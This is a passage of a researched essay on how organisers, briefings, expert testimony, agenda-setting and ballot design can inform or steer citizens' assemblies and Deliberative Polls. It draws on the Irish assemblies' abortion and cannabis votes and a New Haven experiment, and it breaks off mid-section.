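# Influence on randomly selected panels through briefing, expert testimony and facilitation

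## What does random selection protect a panel from, and what does it leave open?

A randomly selected panel is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study a public question and then decide it or recommend an answer. Political scientists also call it a mini-public, because organisers usually balance the group by age, sex and region so that it resembles the population. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot, a practice known as sortition, and courts still use it to select trial juries. Its use has revived in modern times. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, one of the best-known examples, cites an OECD database that lists 89 citizens' assemblies and another 231 citizens' juries and panels around the world.

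Much of the appeal of random selection is independence. Nobody campaigns for a seat or funds a campaign, and nobody knows who will sit until the draw. But members mostly arrive knowing little about the question, so they depend on the organisers (the chair, staff and advisers who run the panel from day to day) to brief them, find speakers and run their discussions. The commissioner (the government, company or other body that orders the panel and receives its result) chooses or approves the organisers, so even a perfectly fair draw doesn't affect who they are.

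### From the draw to the vote

A citizens' assembly brings together roughly 50 to 150 people over several weekends and ends with votes on recommendations. In Ireland, parliament sets up each assembly and gives it a remit, which is the question and the limits on what the members may recommend. The organisers then write to randomly chosen households. Each household may put forward one adult, and the applicants report their age, gender, place of residence, occupation, employment status and language. The organisers then make a second, stratified draw from the applicants, which means they fix in advance how many members each category should have and pick at random within those targets. For the 2023 assembly on drugs use, they wanted 99 members, including 28 from Dublin and 20 aged 65 or over, and met every age and regional target exactly.

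In the information phase, members hear from experts and people with direct experience of the subject, and they can read submissions from the public. Between presentations they talk at small tables, where a professional facilitator runs the discussion and a notetaker records it. The chair and the secretariat propose the programme of work, together with advisory groups that the chair appoints. At the end, the members vote by secret ballot and the secretariat drafts a report. Parliament and government promise to respond to the report, but neither has to accept it.

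The Deliberative Poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, takes less time and produces a different kind of result. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the steps. Researchers interview a random sample about an issue, then invite the respondents to a weekend event. Participants receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against the leading proposals. An advisory board of interested parties has usually checked the document for balance. At the event, participants alternate between randomly assigned small groups and plenary sessions, where they ask a panel of experts and policymakers the questions their groups have prepared. At the end, they answer the original interview questions again.

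A Deliberative Poll reports how participants' answers changed, not a joint recommendation. Many also interview a separate sample that did not take part, so that researchers can subtract the effect of the news on opinions over the same period. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes an additional questionnaire on arrival. Comparing it with the final questionnaire isolates the effect of the weekend, while comparing the first interview with the final questionnaire also includes the effect of the weeks of reading and talking at home.

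An assembly ends with a text that somebody has to draft, while a Deliberative Poll ends with percentages on questions that somebody wrote before the participants met. In both, members learn about the subject largely from material that other people chose.

### What the lottery blocks

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, proposed replacing elections with lottocracy, a system in which lawmakers are chosen by lot, in "Against Elections: The Lottocratic Alternative" (2014), whose abstract The Living Library carries. In an essay excerpted in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero* (2014), he wrote that modern policy is too complicated for most voters to judge whether their representatives are doing a good job, and that powerful interests find elected officials both easy to capture and well worth capturing. These interests can help friendly candidates win, and those candidates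 will need help again at the next election. Removing campaigns and re-election would weaken corporate control of political institutions, he argues in Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*.

He also argues that an interest group can win votes for a candidate by making the candidate seem more likeable, but that it is much harder to instil detailed views about a water bill in someone who has never thought about water bills and has no reason to expect to write one.

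Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that random selection protects a panel in three ways. Nobody can influence who is selected. The people selected have no political career to protect, so a party or an industry can't tempt them with promotion. They also don't share the habits and blind spots of a political class. Bagg draws on the political theorist Peter Stone's idea that any selection procedure that allows good reasons for choosing someone will also allow bad ones. A lottery excludes both, so nobody can pick the wisest candidate or the most pliable one.

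Bribes and threats remain possible after the draw, but Bagg argues that they are crude and easier to police than a hint about a future job. A secret ballot also helps, since a briber can't check how a member voted. Guerrero suggested anonymous votes for a similar reason when readers of Equality by Lot's *Alex Guerrero* (2014) worried about crowds intimidating members.

Random selection protects a panel best when the draw comes late. Late random selection means drawing the deciding panel only shortly before it sits, so that outsiders have almost no time in which they know whom to approach. Lottocracy does not in itself require a late draw. In the design in Guerrero's 2024 book, *Lottocracy*, there are twenty chambers of 450 people, each responsible for one policy area, and members serve for three years. Lobbyists therefore have plenty of time to get to know them, which they would not have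 with a panel that sits for a weekend.

Lobbying panel members privately costs far more before the draw than after it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 3.5 million adults, each with the same chance of getting one of 99 seats. Before the draw, a lobbyist must approach about 35,000 people for each one who will end up on the panel. At 10 euros per approach, reaching all 99 future members costs 35 million euros. The day after the draw, a lobbyist who has the list of names can reach them all for 990 euros.

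A draw in stages, like the Irish one, loses its protection in steps. For example, organisers might write to 20,000 households and receive applications from 1,500 people.

| Stage (illustrative numbers) | Pool | Approaches needed per eventual member |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letters go out | 3,500,000 adults | about 35,000 |
| After the letters | 20,000 households | about 200 |
| After applications close | 1,500 applicants | about 15 |
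| After the final draw | 99 members | 1 |

The organisers hold the lists and move down the table with every stage. An outsider without the lists stays in the top row until the members' names leak or become public. This is one reason Ireland keeps members' personal details confidential, and why any group that contacts a member to influence her views automatically loses its right to take part in the proceedings.

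The table covers only targeted approaches, but a mass campaign can influence a panel without knowing who its members will be. If an industry's advertising shifts the opinions of 10 per cent of the public, a fair draw of 100 people will on average include ten whose opinions it has shifted. Landa and Pevnick (2020) make this point against Guerrero in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* Under lottocracy, they argue, energy companies would still have strong reason to try to influence public opinion on climate change, because future lawmakers would be drawn from the public. Appealing to broad ideological loyalties would be enough, and the companies would not need to explain particular bills.

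Guerrero hopes that members will unlearn the advertising once they sit down with experts, advocates and people the policy affects. That may well be right, and it is a large part of why anyone funds an information phase. But it means that the defence against propaganda spread before the draw depends on how well that phase is run.

### Where the influence goes

Before the draw, anyone who wanted to reach all 99 members had to reach the whole country. After the draw, one person writes a briefing that all 99 receive, with the organisers' authority behind it and a request to read it before Saturday. The briefing can influence members even if its author acts in good faith, because the author has to choose which options to describe and which study to lead with, and it is often hard to find a neutral way to make those choices.

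Landa and Pevnick argue that interested parties would respond to a lottery by changing their methods. A trade group could influence members directly by building a reputation for giving former members good jobs. Members who know they will never hold office again have little to lose by favoring the group to earn one, whereas elected politicians at least have to face voters who may dislike what they did. Interested parties could also influence the information members receive, because people new to a subject depend on civil servants or lobbying firms to tell them what the current law is and how it works. Training would help, but Landa and Pevnick note in a footnote that it raises its own questions about capture, including who runs it and what counts as relevant information.

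They then describe a trade-off. Members who serve long terms learn enough to question the officials, but special interests have years to cultivate them. Short terms remove that opportunity but leave members dependent on whoever briefs them. Late random selection is the extreme case, since it protects the panel by giving outsiders little time to influence members, who then have just as little time to learn. In a Deliberative Poll, participants can read and argue on their own in the weeks between the invitation and the event. Fishkin and Luskin consider this period less than ideal because people mostly talk to those who already agree with them, but it is also the only period in which the organisers don't choose the material.

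Bagg reaches a similar conclusion, although he wants more sortition and thinks that most people can handle complex political questions in a well-designed setting. He worries about how open-ended lawmaking is. Members who must weigh every policy against every other need a great deal of instruction, and each hour of it gives the instructors a chance to influence them. He expects the facilitators of any legislature chosen by lot to become "extremely powerful political players" and the target of intense lobbying. Something similar already happens to regulators, who tend to drift towards an industry's view by default when they depend on it for information.

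This concern has also been raised about a real assembly. One reader discussing Guerrero's paper on the blog Equality by Lot recalled a complaint that permanent staff could determine who advised the members of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, which reviewed the province's voting system in 2004. A review of Guerrero's book *Lottocracy* in Boston Review examines an earlier stage, in which outside groups put forward the proposals that a chamber considers. The reviewer asks who would have the money and organisation to do so, or would even know that a chamber on water quality existed. The answer is probably the water industry, which could bury a proposal for stricter rules under many others.

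Landa and Pevnick's comparison applies only partly to today's panels. It is theoretical, as they acknowledge, because no lottocracy exists to be studied, and its main target is a body with the power to make law. The job-offer problem is much smaller for someone who gives up a few weekends for a modest honorarium, but panel members still depend on briefing, probably more so when the panel is short. The apparently clean record of existing panels is not very reassuring either, because Landa and Pevnick attribute it to low stakes. Deliberative Polls have no authority, and the British Columbia assembly dealt with a subject where it was hard to predict who would win or lose. If they are right, few people have tried hard to capture a panel because few panels have been worth the effort. A commissioner that promises to carry out whatever the panel decides gives people more reason to try.

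As a remedy, Bagg proposes giving panels a smaller task. His citizen oversight juries would sit for days or a few weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether an official ruling favoured a private company over a defined public interest. An advocate would openly argue each side, so jurors would get most of their information from people they know are partisan, and nobody could hide an interest "behind a cloak of neutrality".

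for the challenger, or I find for the official: a juror has no other verdict to give. This removes a lot of the organisers' discretion. It also gives up most of what people want panels for, since many public questions have more than two answers, and somebody still has to write the question.

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects on other grounds. Supporters claim that a panel is a mirror, because its members resemble the public, and that its deliberation is a filter, because it turns raw opinion into considered judgment. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that neither claim can justify giving panels the power to decide. If the justification is that panels filter opinion, a group of experts might do it better, and citizens end up deferring blindly to a select few. If it is that panels mirror the public, the reason to trust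 the members is that they are like everyone else and have no hidden agenda. Whether or not she is right, that reason doesn't apply to the organisers, who design the deliberation but are not a sample of the public.

### Informing and steering

Organisers are there to help a panel learn, so their influence is not suspect in itself. If the panel learned nothing, an ordinary opinion poll would give the same answer for less money. In the 1999 Australian Deliberative Poll on becoming a republic, the organisers brought about a large gain in knowledge: the share of participants who knew how the proposed president could lose office rose from 16 to 73 per cent.

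Steering moves a panel's result towards one party's preference by means other than reasons members could examine and contest. Informing gives members facts and arguments they can examine and contest, whichever way the result then moves. If a speaker at a panel on a congestion charge argues passionately for the charge, but shows her figures and appears alongside an opponent, she is informing members even if she persuades them all. A briefing that accurately reports the gains in air quality but omits a known loss of trade for small shops is steering them, even though every sentence in it is true.

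Participants can learn from a briefing and be steered by it at the same time. Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. This is evidence against the idea that people merely go along with the mood of the group. But it can't show that the material was balanced, because the most attentive readers of a slanted briefing would also learn the most from it and might move the furthest.

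Steering does the most damage as a shared bias, a lean that reaches every table in the same direction. Suppose that 14 facilitators each push their own table by about 10 percentage points, at random and independently, some one way and some the other. Across the panel most of this cancels, and the typical net push is 10 divided by the square root of 14, or about 2.7 points. If a briefing pushes everyone 10 points the same way, the net push is 10 points, and adding tables does nothing to reduce it. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

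Two tests help to tell informing from steering. One is to consider whether equally competent organisers with a different view, using their own briefing and choice of speakers, would have led the same members to the same conclusion. If so, the original organisers' preferences probably didn't decide the result. This replacement test helps to identify omissions, since organisers who oppose the congestion charge would be unlikely to leave out the shops.

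Nobody can test for steering by running the same panel twice with different organisers, because members can't unlearn the first briefing. A real trial needs a second panel, and two panels differ by luck. If the public is evenly divided, two panels of 99 will differ by more than 7 percentage points about a third of the time, even with no steering. A close result may also change because two honest teams made different but defensible choices about what to cover. Swapping organisers also can't reveal a slant that both teams share. If organisers of every persuasion come from the same professional circles, or work under the same narrow remit, the result will stay the same after the swap and still be slanted.

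The same reader on Equality by Lot proposed running several panels on one topic to see whether they agree, with outsiders fixing the agenda and the expert information so that the panels would be comparable. Agreement under those conditions would show that it hardly matters which citizens the lottery picks, but not that the information was fair, because five panels given the same slanted briefing can all reach the same result.

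The other test is whether members could have seen and contested what influenced them. It needs no second panel, and it works well for influences members encounter directly, such as a one-sided speaker or a facilitator who keeps cutting off the same person. It works badly for omissions, because members can't object to a study nobody mentioned or an option that never reached the list, and newcomers to a subject are the least likely to notice what is missing. Members may also be unable to contest what they can see. For example, a panel may have the full text of an economic model but no member who can say whether its assumptions are reasonable. Applied strictly, the test would also wrongly count a good deal of ordinary education as steering, because people often learn by trusting a competent source whose work they couldn't check.

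## Who decides what the panel is asked and what it can vote for?

Members can't easily notice an option that was left off the list, so it matters who writes the list. The best evidence on this comes from Ireland, which has held a Constitutional Convention and five citizens' assemblies since 2012. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) counts 18 topics on which they made recommendations. Ireland has also published drafts, transcripts and vote counts, so anyone can follow a question from the political bargain that produced it to the ballot paper. These records show that politicians and organisers had a great deal of control, but it is much harder to establish whether that control changed any recommendation.

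### Who runs an Irish assembly

In Ireland, parliament sets the remit, but the Taoiseach (prime minister) appoints the chair and the secretary, who decide much of the rest. Courant, a political scientist who observed every session of the 2016–18 assembly, describes this division of labour in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (2021).

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
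|---|---|---|
| Government and parliament | Elected politicians | Decide whether to hold an assembly, on what topics, for how long and with what budget |
| Chair | The Taoiseach's appointee | Runs the meetings, leads the drafting of the ballot, breaks ties |
| Secretariat | Civil servants | Run the process with the chair and pick the other people involved |
| Expert advisory group | Mostly academics | Propose speakers and help prepare the ballot |
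| Steering group | A few of the members | Approve the programme of work |

The rules of the 2016–18 Citizens’ Assembly also made the chair "the sole judge of order".

Saintraint, a researcher at Dublin City University, calls this model "inherently elite driven". When the Taoiseach picks the chair and secretary, politicians are more likely to trust the result, but people with more radical views may never be considered for the job. The practice is also in tension with the OECD's advice to keep organisers at arm's length from the commissioner. In interviews with her and her colleague Jane Suiter, civil servants replied that they already run core public institutions, so running an assembly shouldn't be controversial. There are also practical reasons for using civil servants. Ireland had no deliberation specialists of its own, hiring British contractors would have been politically sensitive, and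 handing the work to a private firm might weaken the state's ability to do it.

The civil servants' reply is a good response to doubts about their competence or honesty. It is a weaker response to the worry about the agenda, because an assembly's secretariat helps to write the options, whereas an official who runs an election doesn't choose the candidates. Still, Saintraint gives examples of officials using their discretion to make the process more open. The teams behind the assemblies on biodiversity loss and on a directly elected mayor for Dublin negotiated a more robust lottery, payment for members, and the inclusion of residents who aren't citizens.

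The chair of the biodiversity assembly, a science communicator and teacher, describes the job in *Reflections from the Chair*. She writes that no formal document apart from the terms of reference lists the chair's functions, so they vary with the person. The chair and secretariat use summaries of the table discussions to draft recommendations, which members then discuss, refine and vote on. She had a casting vote in case of a tie but never needed it. She acknowledges that "a lot of power comes with the role" and wants others in the process to keep it under review.

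Her account also includes examples of how she used that power. She and the secretariat went to the country's largest agricultural show to invite farm groups to address the members, and all the national farming associations did so. A session on the rights of nature was added only because members asked for it. She has good reason to present the process well, but a chair who wanted to hide her influence would probably not have described the trip.

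Courant found that chairs differed considerably in how much influence they gave members. Tom Arnold, who came from an international charity, gave participants in the Convention more say. Mary Laffoy, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired the 2016–18 assembly more strictly and let expert lectures run into discussion time. Courant attributes the difference partly to their professional habits. But Laffoy also had to deal with abortion, where tension was far higher, so comparing the two chairs can't separate the effect of the chair from that of the subject.

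### How an issue reaches the agenda

The Irish experiment began with an agenda that the public had helped to write. In 2011 We the Citizens, a group of academics and activists, held seven open meetings around the country to find recurring concerns, then put three of them to a pilot assembly. One was whether to raise taxes or cut spending, an obvious question during a financial crisis.

The government then gave the Convention eight topics, none of which concerned the economy. The Convention sat from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 citizens and 33 politicians as members. It could choose two more topics after consulting the public, and one of those it chose was economic, social and cultural rights. The government rejected both of the recommendations that followed. The 2016–18 assembly received five topics and could not add any.

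Abortion became one of the five through coalition bargaining. Saintraint and Suiter, in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives*, recount how Fine Gael needed independents to form a minority government in 2016. One of them, Katherine Zappone, had campaigned to repeal the constitutional ban on abortion and made her support depend on it. The Green Party, then in opposition, added climate change to the list by amending the resolution that set up the assembly. When Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil held coalition talks with the Greens four years later, agreeing to an assembly on biodiversity loss let them acknowledge the problem without making firm policy commitments.

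The abortion bargain also changed who sat on the panel. The 99 members in 2016 included no politicians, and nobody gave an official reason. Courant's explanation is that politicians were afraid to take a public position on abortion. One member of parliament told him that some voters had made it clear they would decide their vote on that issue alone.

It is hard to say how the absence of politicians affected the result. Research on the Convention cited by Courant found that its politician members leaned somewhat liberal but appeared to affect the outcome on only one subject, electoral reform, in which they had a personal stake. This gives little reason to think politicians would have changed the abortion vote, although few of the Convention's topics were nearly as divisive.

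Choosing an assembly's topic doesn't determine what it will recommend. The assembly's recommendations on abortion were more liberal than many politicians expected, and the next Taoiseach, Leo Varadkar, at first doubted that the public would go so far. Saintraint and Suiter add that politicians pick and choose among recommendations, which they wouldn't need to do if assemblies just endorsed what their commissioners already wanted.

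But the politicians they interviewed also said that they could generally predict which way an assembly would go, and linked this to the selection, breadth and presentation of the topics. A government that can predict a panel's answers doesn't need to interfere with it, because it can send the panel only the questions whose answers it expects to like and decide the rest itself. Some politicians similarly said they preferred to take their own parties' priorities straight to parliament. Studying a panel's meetings would not reveal this kind of control, because the meetings could still be fair.

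Members have occasionally changed the agenda they were given. The government asked the Convention about lowering the voting age to 17, but members voted for 16. The 2016–18 assembly persuaded parliament to grant three extra weekends and moved climate change from last place to third on its agenda.

### Narrowing the issue

Once an issue is on the agenda, someone has to divide it into sessions. Parliament had asked the 2016–18 assembly how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change, which assumes that Ireland should lead and that the state should do the work. The sessions in autumn 2017 kept mostly to energy, transport and agriculture. These are sensible places to look for emissions, but Courant notes that the programme did not put Ireland's economic model firmly at the centre. Members who thought that the model was the problem therefore had little material to draw on.

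The public could send in submissions on any subject, and 1,185 arrived on climate change. The chair's "signpost document" summarised them for members. The organisers also summarised the submissions on a later topic, and the Citizens’ Assembly's *Final Report on Manner in which Referenda are Held Fixed Term Parliaments* lists that summary among its appendices. Members could read the originals, but at five minutes each the climate submissions would have taken about 99 hours, for a topic that had four days of meetings. The some 12,200 submissions on abortion would have taken roughly 1,000 hours. In practice, then, a submission was most likely to reach most members if the summary featured it prominently.

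The organisers controlled the climate ballot more firmly. Courant reports that Laffoy and the expert advisers turned down most of the changes that members asked for. Laffoy sometimes tested opinion by asking members to call out instead of raising their hands. One member complained to Courant that people would make a suggestion, "some people shout 'No'", and that was the end of it. The same member thought the advisers had too much power over the ballot. Courant's criticism of the organisers is selective, since he considers the earlier procedure on abortion "spotless". His account establishes that Laffoy and the advisers had the final say on the options, but not that any recommendation would have been different if the members had decided them.

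Surveys of members may also provide evidence. In *Beyond Issue Selection*, Saintraint and Suiter use surveys from 2012 to 2023 to study how participants perceived control of the agenda at each stage, from the choice of issue to its framing. Such surveys can identify members who felt constrained, but they probably can't reveal a missing option if none of the members had heard of it.

### The abortion ballots

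In 1983 a referendum added the Eighth Amendment to the Irish constitution as Article 40.3.3. It gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and left abortion lawful only where her life was at risk. After four weekends on the amendment, members of the Citizens' Assembly suggested issues for a ballot paper. The secretariat collated the suggestions and Laffoy led the drafting. She told members that she had met the steering group twice and conferred with the expert advisers every week, for a total of perhaps 15 hours (Citizens' Assembly, 2017, transcript).

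Members received the draft before Easter and met to vote on 22 and 23 April 2017. For all but the simplest ballot, they discussed the wording privately at their tables, put questions to three lawyers from the advisory group and could propose changes. Laffoy could adjourn to consider a change, and she warned that altering one ballot might make it inconsistent with another. After agreeing on the wording, members voted in secret, and a retired returning officer oversaw the count.

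The ballots came in sequence, and each result determined which came next. The Citizens’ Assembly (2017) recorded these results:

| Ballot | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep Article 40.3.3 in full, or not | 12 to keep, 79 not to |
| 2 | Repeal it, or replace or amend it | 39 for repeal, 50 to replace or amend |
| 3 | Authorise parliament to make the law, or put limits in the constitution | 51 for parliament, 38 for constitutional limits |
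| 4B | On what grounds abortion should be lawful, and up to what stage | 64 per cent for no restriction as to reasons |

Before ballot 2, members heard that nobody could be certain what repeal would do. A senior barrister, Brian Murray, had described three possibilities. Parliament might gain sole power over abortion law, the courts might revive the implied rights of the unborn that they had recognised before 1983, or the courts might give priority to a woman's rights to privacy and autonomy. Murray thought the first most likely, and Laffoy told members so but stressed the uncertainty. One table asked what difference the choice would make in practice. The constitutional lawyer Oran Doyle answered that parliament might be unable to carry out everything on the final ballot after a simple repeal, but could certainly do so if the constitution explicitly gave it the power.

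If six members had switched, repeal would have won. The legal advice may well have moved that many, although the ballot was secret, so nobody can tell. Even so, the advice seems to have informed members rather than steered them. An honest lawyer who favoured repeal would have had to admit the same doubt, though he might have spent longer on Murray's view of the most likely outcome. The effect on abortion policy would probably have been small, because the Citizens' Assembly's *Draft Full Ballot Paper* put the same eight grounds for abortion to members whichever route they took.

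The sequence of ballots may have mattered more. Suppose everyone who voted for repeal then voted to give parliament the power, as the remaining option closest to what they wanted. They would account for 39 of the 51 votes for that option on ballot 3, and the other 12 would have come from members who had preferred to replace or amend the article. On a single ballot with all three choices, repeal might then have received 39 votes, constitutional limits 38, and giving parliament the power, the option that actually won, 12. The assumption can't be checked, but it is consistent with the totals.

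With those numbers, the sequence produced a compromise that was acceptable to more members than either alternative was, but a single ballot would have ranked it last. An organiser who knew roughly where the members stood could have chosen either design and defended it as fair.

The headline result also depended on a counting rule that the organisers had written beforehand. For each ground, members could tick "never", up to 12 weeks, up to 22 weeks, no time limit, or no opinion. The secretary, Sharon Finegan, explained in advance that the three permissive boxes would be added together. Of the 64 per cent who wanted no restriction as to reasons, 48 per cent chose 12 weeks, 44 per cent chose 22 and 8 per cent chose no limit, or about 31, 28 and 5 per cent of the whole assembly. "Never" had about 36 per cent, if the percentages leave out members with no opinion, and would have won if each box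 had been counted separately. Adding the permissive boxes was surely right, since their supporters all wanted abortion to be lawful.

Members accepted the first two ballots as drafted and changed the others. The draft of ballot 3 mentioned the rights of the unborn but not those of the woman. In the version they voted on, both options also referred to "any rights of the pregnant woman". They changed the final ballot more, and the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly add 'socio-economic reason'* reported that weekend that the list of grounds grew from eight to thirteen. The Citizens' Assembly's *Revised Ballot Paper 4B* added broader health grounds, socio-economic reasons and a separate question on whether the law should distinguish between physical and mental health.

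Allowing abortion for socio-economic reasons won 72 per cent support, eight points more than allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The original draft would not have let members accept the first but reject the second. The members changed the wording, and this is the clearest case in the Irish records of wording changing what a panel recommended.

### The one-vote margin on cannabis

The 2023 assembly on drugs use had its closest vote on cannabis. According to the Citizens' Assembly's official counts, 74 of 87 members first rejected the existing approach to possession for personal use. Then 51 chose a "hybrid" policy, with different approaches for different drugs, so the assembly voted separately on cannabis, psychedelics, cocaine and all other drugs.

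Each of these ballots offered five options, which members could rank in order of preference. The count eliminated the least popular option, passed its ballots to whichever remaining option each voter had ranked next, and repeated this until two were left. For cannabis it went like this:

| Option | First count | Health diversion out | Tolerance out | Status quo out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalisation and regulation | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
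| Comprehensive health-led | 23 | 25 | 32 | 39 |
| Status quo | 10 | 13 | 13 | – |
| Tolerance | 9 | 9 | – | – |
| Health diversion | 8 | – | – | – |
| No further preference | – | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Legalisation led until the last count and lost by one vote. It would have won by 13 if only first preferences had counted. The organisers' choice of voting method isn't suspicious, since Irish voters rank candidates in their own elections and a different Irish team would probably have used the same method. The sequence of questions didn't work against legalisation either. Only 7 of 87 members chose it when they considered a single policy for all drugs, so a separate vote on cannabis gave it a far better chance.

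The Journal, an Irish news site, reported one member's complaint that the organisers hadn't explained the voting system properly and that a number of people had marked only one option. Another member, Kerry Anne Lawless, claimed that more than 15 others had been confused. In Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens want to improve Irish drug policy*, she says that she and others asked the chair to rerun the ballot and that he showed no interest in even putting the idea to members.

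The count helps somewhat in judging this complaint. A member who marked only legalisation lost nothing, because that option was never eliminated and her vote counted to the end. The nine ballots that dropped out came from supporters of the status quo or health diversion, and none of the ballots that transferred from those two options went to legalisation. If the nine had ranked every option, the health-led option's lead would probably have grown, and a yes-or-no vote on legalising cannabis might have failed by about ten votes. But this assumes that confused members marked their first preference correctly. A rerun could have tested that, and would have been worth the time because the margin was only one vote.

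The ballot's wording is harder to dismiss. It made "comprehensive health-led" and "legalisation and regulation" rival options, but Crainn's *Statement on the Citizens’ Assembly* (2023) points out that Germany was treating regulated cannabis as a health measure. Crainn also complains that the terms of reference hindered a full debate. It campaigns for cannabis reform and has an obvious interest in the result, but a member who wanted cannabis policy to put health first could easily have felt that only the "health-led" label described her view. If a single voter had moved from the health-led option to legalisation because of a label or an option's position on the page, the result would have flipped. Nobody tried a second wording or order, so there is no way to know whether either affected the vote.

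The Irish Times (2024) observed that the recommendation was well aligned with the views of Cabinet members. The chair, Paul Reid, a former head of the national health service, said in RTÉ's *Citizens’ Assembly to vote on drug use recommendations* that he had not discussed the assembly with any minister. A result that suits the government is weak evidence of steering, and this one was decided by a single ballot paper, a margin that anyone trying to secure the result would have had good reason to avoid.

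The members had asked for different approaches to different drugs but chose the same one for all of them. The Citizens’ Assembly could therefore list a comprehensive health-led response as one recommendation, which on its own would not show how divided the members had been over cannabis. The next day, they passed a motion requiring the final report to reflect "the tightness" of the vote, according to The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023).

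## How far do briefing materials move opinion, compared with discussion?

Panel members often learn what the options are from a briefing, days or weeks before they vote. They all receive the same briefing, so any bias in it reaches all of them. How much this matters depends on how far a briefing moves opinion. Several researchers have tried to measure that by separating the effect of the reading from the effect of what people say and hear at the event, and their results conflict. In some studies most of the change came before the discussion, while in others people who had only read the material hardly changed their views.

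### How organisers write a briefing

A Deliberative Poll relies on its advisory board of interested parties to catch any bias in the draft briefing. Partisan readers are good at this. An airline representative, for example, will notice at once if the case for a longer runway is missing, but she is less likely to notice the absence of an argument that nobody on the board would want to use. If a third option would hurt both sides, their representatives may even be happy to leave it out.

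We the Citizens, the Irish pilot assembly of 2011, had a simpler procedure. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, report that the organisers recruited experts to write short papers setting out both sides of each argument. The experts then presented their main points at the event and answered questions from the tables. The session on tax and spending had two experts, but the two sessions on political reform had one each, so a member who thought a paper on political reform was unfair had to question the person who had probably written it.

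The briefing also affects what members talk about. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, write that facilitators at a Deliberative Poll try to get the groups to consider every argument in the briefing. This stops a group from ignoring one side. It also makes the briefing a checklist for the discussion, and nobody has the job of raising arguments it leaves out.

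### How an accurate briefing can lean

In March 2002, Farrar and colleagues ran a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on whether the regional airport should expand, maintain or end its passenger service, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new commercial development. They also tested what participants knew, asking, for example, about tax rates, which tend to be lowest in the towns with the most valuable property. That fact is true and relevant, but it is also a large part of the case for sharing. Opponents would rather start with the roads and policing that a town must pay for when a business moves in. A briefing that gave the tax rates but left out those costs would favour sharing.

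Wording can also favour one side. The New Haven questionnaire described the option of not sharing as maintaining "local control", which sounds like a principle. "Keeping all the money" would describe the same policy but sound selfish. The order of the arguments also matters if some readers stop halfway, because they will know only the case that came first.

The list of options can make a policy look moderate or extreme. New Haven participants considered four options: local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives for sharing, and compulsory sharing. By the end they favoured the two in the middle. If the list had run from voluntary agreements to a full merger of town budgets, compulsory sharing might have looked like a compromise.

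The treatment of uncertainty is probably the hardest part of a briefing to vet, because every forecast is uncertain to some degree and a short document can't mention that every time. The test also included the fact that keeping the airport's service as it was would have required significant investment. A briefing could give a single figure for that investment and dwell on how unreliable passenger forecasts are, making expansion look risky. It could just as accurately give a single figure for future passenger numbers and dwell on the risk that building costs will rise.

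### What happened when half the participants had only read

The New Haven event was also an experiment. The researchers interviewed 1,032 people by telephone, sent the briefing to those who said they would come, and paid the 133 who turned up $200 each. They randomly assigned the participants to 16 small groups. Eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, while the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday everyone discussed both. Participants answered the same questions at recruitment, after the Saturday morning session and at the end.

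After the morning session, everyone had received a briefing on both issues but had discussed only one. The scores below run from −1 to 1. A higher airport score means stronger support for expanding the service over ending it, and a higher revenue score means stronger support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control.

| Issue | Discussed on Saturday morning | At recruitment | After the morning session | At the end |
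|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Revenue sharing | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Airport | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

On revenue sharing, participants who had only the briefing and any conversations at home did not shift their views. Those who had discussed the issue moved by 0.313, and the others caught up after their own discussion. At recruitment, state incentives would have beaten every other option in a head-to-head vote, but by the end voluntary agreements would have. In each half of the sample, this switch happened during the period when that half discussed the issue.

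On the airport, by contrast, support for expansion had fallen in both halves by Saturday lunchtime, including the half that had not yet discussed it, and the afternoon session did not lower it further in that half. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of this smaller change happened before the event. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on revenue sharing, because their standard errors are consistent with a morning-session effect on the airport of anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.27. The top of that range is not far below the effect on revenue sharing.

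They suggest that the difference lies in how familiar the issues were. People who had already heard the arguments would be less likely to change their minds over a weekend. In the year before the event, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also knew more about the airport at the start, answering 39 per cent of the questions on it correctly against 25 per cent for revenue sharing, although there were only two questions on each.

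Information, as well as talk, may have contributed to the revenue-sharing result. Each session included both small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts and advocates, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants who discussed revenue sharing first went from 24 to 64 per cent correct on questions about it by lunchtime, while those who had only received the briefing went from 27 to 34. Many participants had apparently taken in little of the briefing at home. The session may have changed their minds partly by teaching them the same facts, in which case any slant in the briefing would also have influenced opinion during Saturday's sessions.

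### The Irish readers who never met

We the Citizens came closer to testing a briefing by itself. One hundred people attended the weekend. Another 250 who were interested but could not come agreed to receive the papers on tax and spending at home, and interviewers reached 101 of them again afterwards. Interviewers also spoke twice to a control group that received nothing.

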